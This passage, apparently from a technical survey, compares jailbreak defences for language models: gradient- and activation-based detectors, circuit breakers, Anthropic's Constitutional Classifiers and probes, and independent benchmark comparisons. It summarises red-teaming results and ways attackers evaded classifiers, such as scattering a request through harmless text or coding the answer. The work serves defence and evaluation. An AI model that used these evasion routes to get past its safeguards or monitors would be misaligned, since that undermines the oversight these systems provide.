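GradSafe doesn't require training a classifier, but it outperformed Llama Guard, which Meta had fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, GradSafe found 67% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard found 40%. About three-quarters of the prompts each system flagged were harmful. On XSTest, GradSafe caught 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Its precision there implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones.

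XSTest's unsafe prompts are short, plain requests, and only some of ToxicChat's are jailbreaks. The results therefore don't show how well GradSafe detects disguised requests. Later independent studies tested this.

GradSafe also depends on the target's safety training. When Xie and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 before safety training, its area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest fell from 0.94 to 0.57. Guessing would give about 0.44. They couldn't run GradSafe on GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

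### Gradient Cuff: estimating a gradient from repeated answers

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use a different gradient. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as the chance that the target doesn't refuse it:

$$\phi(x) = 1 - \Pr(\text{refusal} \mid x).$$

Gradient Cuff first gets ten answers to the prompt and blocks it if more than half are refusals. If the prompt passes, the program adds a small random vector to every token's embedding. It gets ten more answers and sees whether the share of refusals has changed, then does the same with nine other random vectors. If $f$ is the measured share of answers that aren't refusals, $e(x)$ the prompt's embeddings, $u_i$ the random vectors and $\mu$ their scale, the estimated gradient is

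$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f\big(e(x) + \mu u_i\big) - f\big(e(x)\big)}{\mu}\, u_i.$$

The model should answer a question about getting wax out of a rug with or without these changes, so the question's gradient is about zero. Hu and colleagues found that a small change to a jailbreak was more likely to bring back a refusal, which gives a larger gradient. The defence blocks a prompt if its gradient is longer than a threshold, which they set so that the defence would refuse at most 5% of a separate set of harmless prompts.

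With $N$ answers per version and $P$ random vectors, the number of target calls is up to

$$N(P+1) = 10 \times 11 = 110.$$

The first step needs only text, but the second needs access to the embeddings. The table therefore shows roughly what the extra access added, averaged over six kinds of attack.

| Version | Llama 2, attacks refused | Llama 2, harmless refused | Vicuna, attacks refused | Vicuna, harmless refused |
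|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

Part of the gain may come from making 11 times as many calls. When Hu and colleagues adapted an automated rewriting attack to the defence, it refused 36% of the attacks on Vicuna, down from 69%. The optimised strings they adapted did hardly any better than the originals.

### Token Highlighter: weakening the most influential tokens

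The same three researchers later developed a much cheaper method, described in Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*. It calculates how strongly each token in the prompt affects the chance that the answer will be "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, that token's influence is

$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ln p(\text{“Sure, I'd like to help you with this.”} \mid x) \right\rVert.$$

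The program multiplies the embeddings of the most influential quarter of the tokens by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The target then answers this weakened version of the prompt. Deleting the tokens would be the same as setting $\beta$ to 0.

In the examples Hu and colleagues examined of attacks with an optimised string, all the highlighted tokens were inside the string. In harmless questions, the highlighted tokens were often punctuation marks or words such as "How". The rug question has 12 tokens, so Token Highlighter would weaken three of them, perhaps including "How" and the question mark. The question would probably still be clear.

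On Vicuna, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for Gradient Cuff. The right value of $\beta$ differs between models (Hu and colleagues chose 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2), and small changes can matter a lot. This table shows Token Highlighter combined with self-reminders.

| $\beta$ | ASR | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder only | 42.7% | 68.4% |
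| 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

GradSafe and Token Highlighter take about the same amount of work, while Gradient Cuff takes far more.

| Defence | Access | Work on top of the normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Weights and their gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient Cuff | Token embeddings | Up to 110 target calls |
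| Token Highlighter | Token embeddings and their gradients | One forward and one backward pass |

A backward pass computes the gradients and typically takes one to two times as much computation as a forward pass. Both passes take little time compared with generating a long answer.

### TERM: changing activations during the answer

Many defences that change activations push them in a fixed direction, such as one linked to refusals. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks differ too much for one direction to work against them all. Their method, Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation (TERM), instead changes the strength of the model's own computations. It needs no training or second model.

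TERM uses two features of a model's layers. The first is attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention entropy measures how widely this is spread. For attention weights $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ earlier tokens, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. The second is the residual update, the change that a layer makes to the activations it receives.

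1. While the target reads the prompt, TERM records the average attention entropy at one layer, $H_{\text{base}}$.
2. As the target writes, TERM measures the entropy over the latest few tokens, $H_t$. It subtracts the baseline and a small margin $\delta$ to get $\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$.
3. It divides $\Delta H_t$ by a running measure of its usual size and converts the result into a signal $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1.
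4. It averages the signal over time and multiplies the layer's update for the latest few tokens by a factor $\omega_t$.

With the reference settings for Llama-3.1-8B, the last step is

$$C_t = 0.5\,C_{t-1} + 0.5\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - 9\,C_t).$$

A factor of 1 leaves the update unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Since $C_0$ is 0, a first signal close to 1 raises $C_t$ to about 0.5, and full reversal requires only 0.22. In practice, TERM therefore mostly either leaves the update unchanged or fully reverses it, with little gradual scaling in between. Results without negative factors support this reading: that version stopped only 41.7% of attacks, compared with 97.0% for the full method and 38.1% for no defence.

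Dang and colleagues don't treat the entropy as a measure of harm, since harmless answers can raise it too. They found that TERM moved activations for harmful prompts towards those typical of refusals, and activations for harmless prompts away from them. They don't fully explain why reversing one layer's update has opposite effects on the two kinds of prompt.

Dang and colleagues compared TERM with seven other defences. ROSE and Self-CD adjust how the model picks the next token, while Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical, InferAligner, CAST and AdaSteer steer its activations. The main tests used three models, seven kinds of attack and two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, XSTest and OKTest. Of the seven other defences, AdaSteer stopped the most attacks on every model.

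| Target | Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.1% | 5.6% |
| | AdaSteer | 91.9% | 2.1% |
| | TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| | AdaSteer | 91.7% | 8.9% |
| | TERM | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 30.3% | 13.7% |
| | AdaSteer | 85.9% | 7.2% |
| | TERM | 89.3% | 6.8% |

TERM refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended models did, which is unusual for a jailbreak defence. It kept 94% of the undefended model's writing speed. Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 2.7 points on Llama, 3.8 on Qwen and 0.1 on Gemma.

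Some of the undefended results look odd. Undefended Llama stopped none of the attacks written in a cipher, but the version of TERM without negative factors stopped 99% of them, even though it did little against most other attacks. On one role-play attack, the undefended model stopped 57% and that version of TERM stopped none. The researchers may have tested the baselines in a different set-up. Without the cipher attacks, TERM and AdaSteer would be level on Gemma at about 88%, though TERM would still lead on the other two models.

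The benefit also varied widely among other models. TERM raised the share of attacks stopped from 45% to 87% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 67% to 68% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3.5-9B, which stopped 94.6% without a defence, TERM added one percentage point.

Some of TERM's failures don't show up in these averages. On Qwen3-14B, TERM stopped 15.9% of attack prompts that had worked without it, but another 8.6% worked only with TERM. It also made the model refuse 6.0% of the harmless prompts that it had previously answered, and answer 1.6% that it had previously refused. Dang and colleagues left adaptive and multi-turn attacks for future work.

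### Circuit breakers: changing the weights in advance

An earlier method makes a similar change permanent by training the model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that people can ask for harmful help in endless ways, but that the harmful answers must all rely on similar activations. They therefore trained models so that those activations no longer led to a usable answer.

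The training data has a harmful set and a harmless set. If $r(x)$ is the original model's activations for a text and $r'(x)$ the new model's, the training minimises

$$c_1 \max\big(0,\, \cos(r(x_{\text{harmful}}),\, r'(x_{\text{harmful}}))\big) + c_2 \,\big\lVert r(x_{\text{harmless}}) - r'(x_{\text{harmless}}) \big\rVert.$$

The first part pushes the activations for harmful text to be perpendicular to their original direction, and the second keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged. The weight $c_1$ falls during training while $c_2$ rises. Models with good safety training rarely produce harmful answers to learn from, so Zou and colleagues gave them the text of harmful answers without the requests.

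Across nine kinds of attack and plain requests, the average ASR fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained directly on attacks scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and had an average ASR of 31.7%.

Circuit breakers add no computation at run time, and unlike a separate filter, they stay in place when someone downloads the model. But people who have the weights can attack in ways that users of a chatbot can't. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, changed the input embeddings directly and succeeded every time. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 10% to 16% for that kind of attack. This result doesn't show that an attacker limited to text would do as well.

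*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The add-on is a two-layer network that reads the target model's activations at the end of the prompt, produces one extra embedding and inserts it in the middle of the model. The embedding depends on the prompt, unlike RPO's fixed string, and the network runs only once per answer.

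### Noise injection with and without internal access

It is hard to tell how much internal access helps by comparing different defences, because they differ in many other ways too. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026), whose lead authors also developed disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, tests one defence at two levels of access. The defence looks for a small change that makes the target refuse a prompt. If it finds one within a fixed number of tries, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

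With access to the model's internals, the program adds noise to a token's embedding, usually that of the last token. Changing one number in the embedding worked as well as changing several. The amount of noise matters more, because too little has no effect and too much produces gibberish. Lin and colleagues found that most successful changes moved the embedding close to one of a few "anchor" tokens, so the program tries those directions first and then random amounts.

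The text-only version runs the search on an open model and replaces each altered embedding with the closest real words. It then sends the altered prompts to the target model and flags the original prompt if the target refuses any of them. For the tests in this table, the open model and the target were the same model.

| Target and attack | Caught with internal access | Caught with text only |
|---|---|---|
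| Vicuna-13B, optimised strings | 99% | 87% |
| Vicuna-13B, automated rewriting | 100% | 72% |
| Vicuna-13B, several strategies combined | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, optimised strings | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, automated rewriting | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several strategies combined | 52% | 71% |

Internal access helped against most attacks, but the text-only version did better against the newest and strongest one, probably because it tries many altered prompts and needs only one refusal. On GPT-4.1, using many altered prompts instead of one raised the text-only version's detection rate from 33% to 71% for automated rewriting and from 18% to 56% for the combined attack.

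Trying more altered prompts probably also causes more false alarms, as extra checks do in erase-and-check. Lin and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 0% to 2% for the version with internal access but don't report a rate for the text-only version, so we can't compare the two on false alarms.

The search also takes the most tries on harmless prompts. It stops when it finds a refusal, so a harmless prompt normally uses up every try. Detection reached about 90% with 50 tries, so the rug question would take all 50. Each try can end once it is clear whether the target is refusing, but 50 short tries could still take longer than the answer itself.

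With internal access, the attack success rate rose only slightly when the attacks searched against the defended model. For the combined attack, it rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna and from 29% to 30% on Qwen.

### Who can use these defences

The main advantage of internal access is that it can provide useful signals with very little computation. SPD and GradSafe take less computation than calling a guard model of the same size that writes out its reasoning, and TERM slows the answer by about 6%. SPD, GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and the noise-injection defence also pass accepted prompts on unchanged, so they harm ordinary questions only by wrongly flagging them. Token Highlighter and TERM, however, can change the answer to any question.

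A defender has to set up most of these methods again for each model. SPD needs new examples of successful attacks, Token Highlighter needs a new $\beta$, and TERM needs a new choice of layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and colleagues got the best results by changing layer 12. Changing layer 32 instead made the model refuse at least 96% of the safe XSTest prompts. Finding the anchor tokens for noise injection took about 30 hours on one GPU, although the anchors for Qwen2.5 also worked fairly well on Qwen3-8B.

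Running the defences may also require changes to the software that serves the model. This software usually runs only forward passes, so it can discard the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. Fast versions of attention often avoid storing the attention weights that TERM needs. A company that processes many users' prompts in one batch would have to apply a different change to each prompt.

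Customers who rent a model through an API can't make any of these changes. At best they can use SPD if the provider returns token probabilities, or the text-only version of noise injection if they have an open model for the search. Obidov and colleagues assume that the defender is the model's developer or the organisation running it. A large developer can spread the set-up work over many prompts, as Anthropic does with probes, small classifiers run on a model's activations.

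## Constitutional Classifiers: from separate classifiers to internal probes

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers changed from a black-box defence to a white-box one within a year. The January 2025 version puts two separate text-only classifiers around Claude, Anthropic's chatbot model. The 2026 version first checks Claude's own activations and calls a separate classifier only if that check gives a high score. Claude answers each prompt only once in both versions.

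Both versions cover a narrow subject, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### The 2025 system

The "constitution" is a written list of topics to allow or block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include common medications and high-school chemistry, while the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turn this list into training data:

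1. A model without safety training writes requests on the listed topics, along with answers to them.
2. A program varies these texts, for example by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers.

To cover a new subject, the developers can edit the list and repeat the process.

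The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier might not recognise a coded answer as harmful.

After each token Claude writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the program stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore watch the answer appear, which a vote over ten copies doesn't allow.

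Each training answer has only one label, harmful or harmless, but the classifier needs a score at every token. If $s_t$ is its score after token $t$, the training compares the label with

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. In use, a single score over the threshold ends the answer for good, so the highest score so far is what matters. But training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the classifier's weights.

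### Red-teaming the prototype

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for weaknesses in a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet by attacking it, a practice called red-teaming. They estimate that 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They treat this kind of calculation only as an illustration. A real attacker could retry the failed steps or look elsewhere for the missing information.

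The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and sent in 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

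Some of the partial successes were weaker than they looked. The automated grader awarded points for technical details, so participants could score well by rewording a question into a more innocent one or by getting very long answers. In one report, an apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attack prompts against different versions of the system. The success rate was about 14% with Claude's ordinary safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

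The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which is too much for a general assistant. The red-teaming therefore shows that classifiers can be hard to bypass when the developer accepts that many refusals, but a usable version needs to be tested separately.

### The revised version and its rise in refusals

For the revised version, Sharma and colleagues added many more harmless topics to the constitution and reset the thresholds. They trained the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and tested them only on chemical weapons. On automated attacks, including kinds that weren't in the training data, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

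No human red-teamers attacked this version in the study. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also reports that the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype and that the low refusal figure comes from the updated version.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 extra refusals. With so few, another sample of 5,000 could easily have shown a rise of 0.2 or 0.6 points.

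The figure also depends on how much the constitution forbids. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Even with the chemical-weapons version, refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

### Linear probes

Running two more language models on every conversation is expensive. A linear probe avoids most of that cost by using activations that the target model has already computed. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

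$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, 1 and −2, and $b = 0$, the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. A real probe does the same with many thousands of activations. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but not the target model.

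Each activation needs one multiplication and one addition. For a probe that uses 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers, that comes to

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token.}$$

A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report similar savings in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detected conversations that might lead to serious harm about as well as medium-sized language models did, using about a millionth of the computation.

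*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors that need little compute on prompts about biological weapons. A simple probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a few harmful sentences have little effect on the average of a long prompt. A better probe scored every token and used the highest value of a moving average of those scores. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the target model.

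They also copied the target model's final layer and retrained the copy as a classifier. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the target. The layer itself used perhaps 4%, though that number is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

None of the attackers in this study had targeted the probes, because their prompts came from the earlier red-teaming, which used different models and classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might perform worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

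### Judging the answer with its conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in the 2025 design. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking text and having the model reassemble it. They could also get past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the prompt.

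Such tricks make the model less capable, some much more than others. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but scored 32% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. An attacker might find a version that reduces capability even less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the whole conversation, including the answer so far, every few tokens as the answer is generated. If the answer uses harmless-looking code words, the classifier also has the prompt that assigned them. This design needed about 50% more compute than the 2025 one because a larger classifier now had to process the answers.

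### A first stage that escalates

To reduce compute, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first score every exchange with a less compute-intensive classifier. It passes suspicious exchanges to the full classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself block the user, so the developer can set that classifier's threshold low.

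The final system uses a linear probe as the first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the program combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Here $z$ is a score before $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The probe thus determines which exchanges to escalate and also contributes to the final decision.

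Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing. A weighted average doesn't work exactly like this, but it benefits from the same effect.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in their rankings than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier make more independent errors. Combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for the combinations using the test data, which may slightly overstate the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

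On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. But it flagged more harmless science questions, which is another reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

Two changes to the training were important. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. The second concerns harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly. Suppose two chemistry answers have the same opening, and only one goes on to something forbidden. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although there is nothing harmful in it. The new training instead weights each position $t$ by

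$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with a score of 3. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily against it.

### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage system as

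$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5%.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and the Haiku classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange. Running it on every exchange would take a million units. With the probe in front, the classifier runs on only 55,000 exchanges. The probe itself uses close to no compute, so the total is about 55,000 units, or about one-eighteenth as much.

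The first stage of the earlier cascade was a small classifier that used about a third of a unit per exchange and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The total is roughly 333,000 + 100,000 = 433,000 units, nearly eight times as much as with the probe, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

They also report about 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. This figure is larger than 18 because the original classifier was an older, less efficient model, so some of the saving does not come from probes.

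Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Opus is a large model, so the same classifier would probably add a higher percentage to the compute of a smaller one.

The cascade's obvious weakness is that the second stage never checks an exchange the probe scores as safe, so an attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low doesn't have to evade the larger classifier.

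### A refusal rate of 0.05%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025, in a shadow deployment where it made decisions but did not act on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 5.5% if the probe had refused everything it flagged. In the example above, the system would have refused 500 of the million exchanges and allowed the other 54,500 that the probe escalated.

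Anthropic calls the 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares a share of queries with the earlier 0.38-point rise in the share of conversations refused. If conversations had ten queries each, a rate of 0.05% per query could affect up to 0.5% of conversations.

The study's own comparison of four designs is fairer. The compute column shows each defence's cost relative to the first row.

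| Design | Compute | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in a cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the first design and the last, and the two designs in between refused slightly less often than the last. The rates come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much, but the saving in compute is much clearer.

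An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a higher rate for a few users. If 1% of queries were about chemistry or biology and all the refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of those queries. The study doesn't report a refusal rate for chemistry and biology queries in real traffic.

### The second round of red-teaming

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It took 30 hours to find. No one found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight.

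One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a strong result, but it is too few to rank the designs precisely. At the rate found for the 2025 design, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If each attempt were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference from the earlier cascade could easily be luck.

A bounty programme can also miss a universal jailbreak. Participants in the programme didn't find one for the earlier cascade, but expert red-teamers outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers found one.

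Anthropic built the system, chose the target questions, paid the participants and designed the grading. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank the UK and US government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but don't report these groups' results separately.

The tests also cover only CBRN questions, so they provide no evidence about requests for malware, fraud or harassment, which this constitution isn't designed to block. The low refusal rate probably also depends on this narrow scope, since few people ask a chatbot anything close to weapons chemistry. Requests related to cyberattacks would be harder to classify, because security staff and criminals often ask for the same things.

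### Probes at other developers

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They trained mainly on short prompts, and many probes failed on long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens in one test set.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
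|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe with short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a million ordinary tokens can still outweigh a short request. The third probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, much as a windowed perplexity filter does.

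Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

OpenAI also uses probes. The clearest public description, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), lists activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models rather than jailbreaks by users.

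*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a small recurrent network that Reflection AI trained on the activations of its Beam model. The network updates a running summary at each token, so earlier messages can affect the current score. In a deliberately difficult test on recordings of long sessions in which Beam or another model used tools, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model instructed to classify the text, caught 72.7%. The network also flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in that test, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers flagged fewer than 0.1% of the coding sessions, although they checked whole sessions instead of every token.

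When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe cut the overall success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still evaded the probe, even though the attacker had never received feedback from it.

The probe needed little computation but still slowed the service. With 64 simultaneous users, running it on the same GPUs as Beam cut throughput by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but increased the number of GPUs from four to five, or 25%.

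## Independent comparisons and repeated attacks

Most of the results so far come from each defence's developers, who chose their own attacks, target models and judges. Three studies published or revised in 2026 compared many defences under the same conditions. Together they tested SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, back-translation, RPO, GradSafe, self-reminders and several guard models, but none included AlcaTRAz, DoubtProbe, TERM or Anthropic's classifiers.

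### Nine defences on eleven models

Hong and colleagues tested six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and five small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used 20 kinds of attack and nine defences. Four of the attacks and four of the defences needed access that only the open models allowed. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as settings too, this gave

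$$6 \times 17 \times 6 + 5 \times 21 \times 10 = 1{,}662 \text{ combinations,}$$

and they tried each on the same 100 harmful requests.

Hong and colleagues sent 300 candidate requests to 29 undefended models and kept the 50 that the models answered most often and the 50 that they answered least often, so the requests weren't typical. The first 50 test whether a defence can stop requests that models would answer even without an attack, and the other 50 leave room for an attack to raise the answer rate. A GPT-4.1-mini judge marked each answer without seeing the prompt.

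The tests of benign performance used 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 open-ended prompts, half of them from IFEval. The table gives changes in percentage points. Without a defence, the average ASR was about 26.5% on hosted models and 37.9% on open ones, so no defence could have reduced it by more than those amounts.

| Defence | ASR cut, hosted | ASR cut, open | Multiple choice, hosted / open | IFEval, hosted / open | Time per run |
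|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 23.8 | 35.4 | −60.6 / −34.0 | −54.1 / −32.5 | 9.1 s |
| Back-translation | 22.0 | 27.7 | −78.5 / −58.7 | −60.0 / −39.2 | 15.1 s |
| Input filter | 16.8 | 30.5 | −69.0 / −55.2 | −62.6 / −45.6 | 5.6 s |
| JailGuard | 10.0 | 20.3 | −18.2 / −11.0 | −12.4 / −19.2 | 79.9 s |
| SmoothLLM | 3.8 | 7.2 | −2.8 / +1.4 | −9.7 / −13.9 | 104.4 s |
| PrimeGuard | – | 31.0 | – / −4.0 | – / −9.9 | 23.7 s |
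| Perplexity filter | – | 2.7 | – / −0.8 | – / 0.0 | 1.2 s |
| GradSafe | – | 1.3 | – / −3.0 | – / −0.3 | 12.1 s |
| RPO | – | −3.2 | – / −1.8 | – / −7.2 | 12.8 s |

SmoothLLM was the slowest defence and one of the weaker ones. The output filter cut ASR the most on both groups of models, but it also ruined most ordinary answers. PrimeGuard, which has a model judge how risky a request is and handles the request accordingly, came closest to combining strong protection with modest damage to ordinary answers.

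The ASR cut is a net figure, because a defence can also turn a safe answer into a harmful one. On hosted models, SmoothLLM did this on 6.7% of attacked prompts. Since its net cut was 3.8 points, it must have turned harmful answers into safe ones on about 10.5% of prompts. For RPO on open models, the same calculation gives about 14.5% made safe and 17.7% made harmful.

Some of these reversals may have happened because the automated attacks searched again against each defended model and found better prompts. But RPO also turned safe answers into harmful ones on 19.5% of requests sent with no attack, which a new search can't explain.

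RPO's result also depends on the judge. With the main judge, RPO raised ASR by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.3). With a HarmBench classifier, it cut ASR by 0.8 points, which could easily be zero, and with a search for refusal phrases, it cut ASR by 2.0 points. The effect also varied by attack. RPO cut the success rate of two types of attack by 36 points each and raised that of four others by 15 to 26 points.

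### Why the results don't rank levels of access

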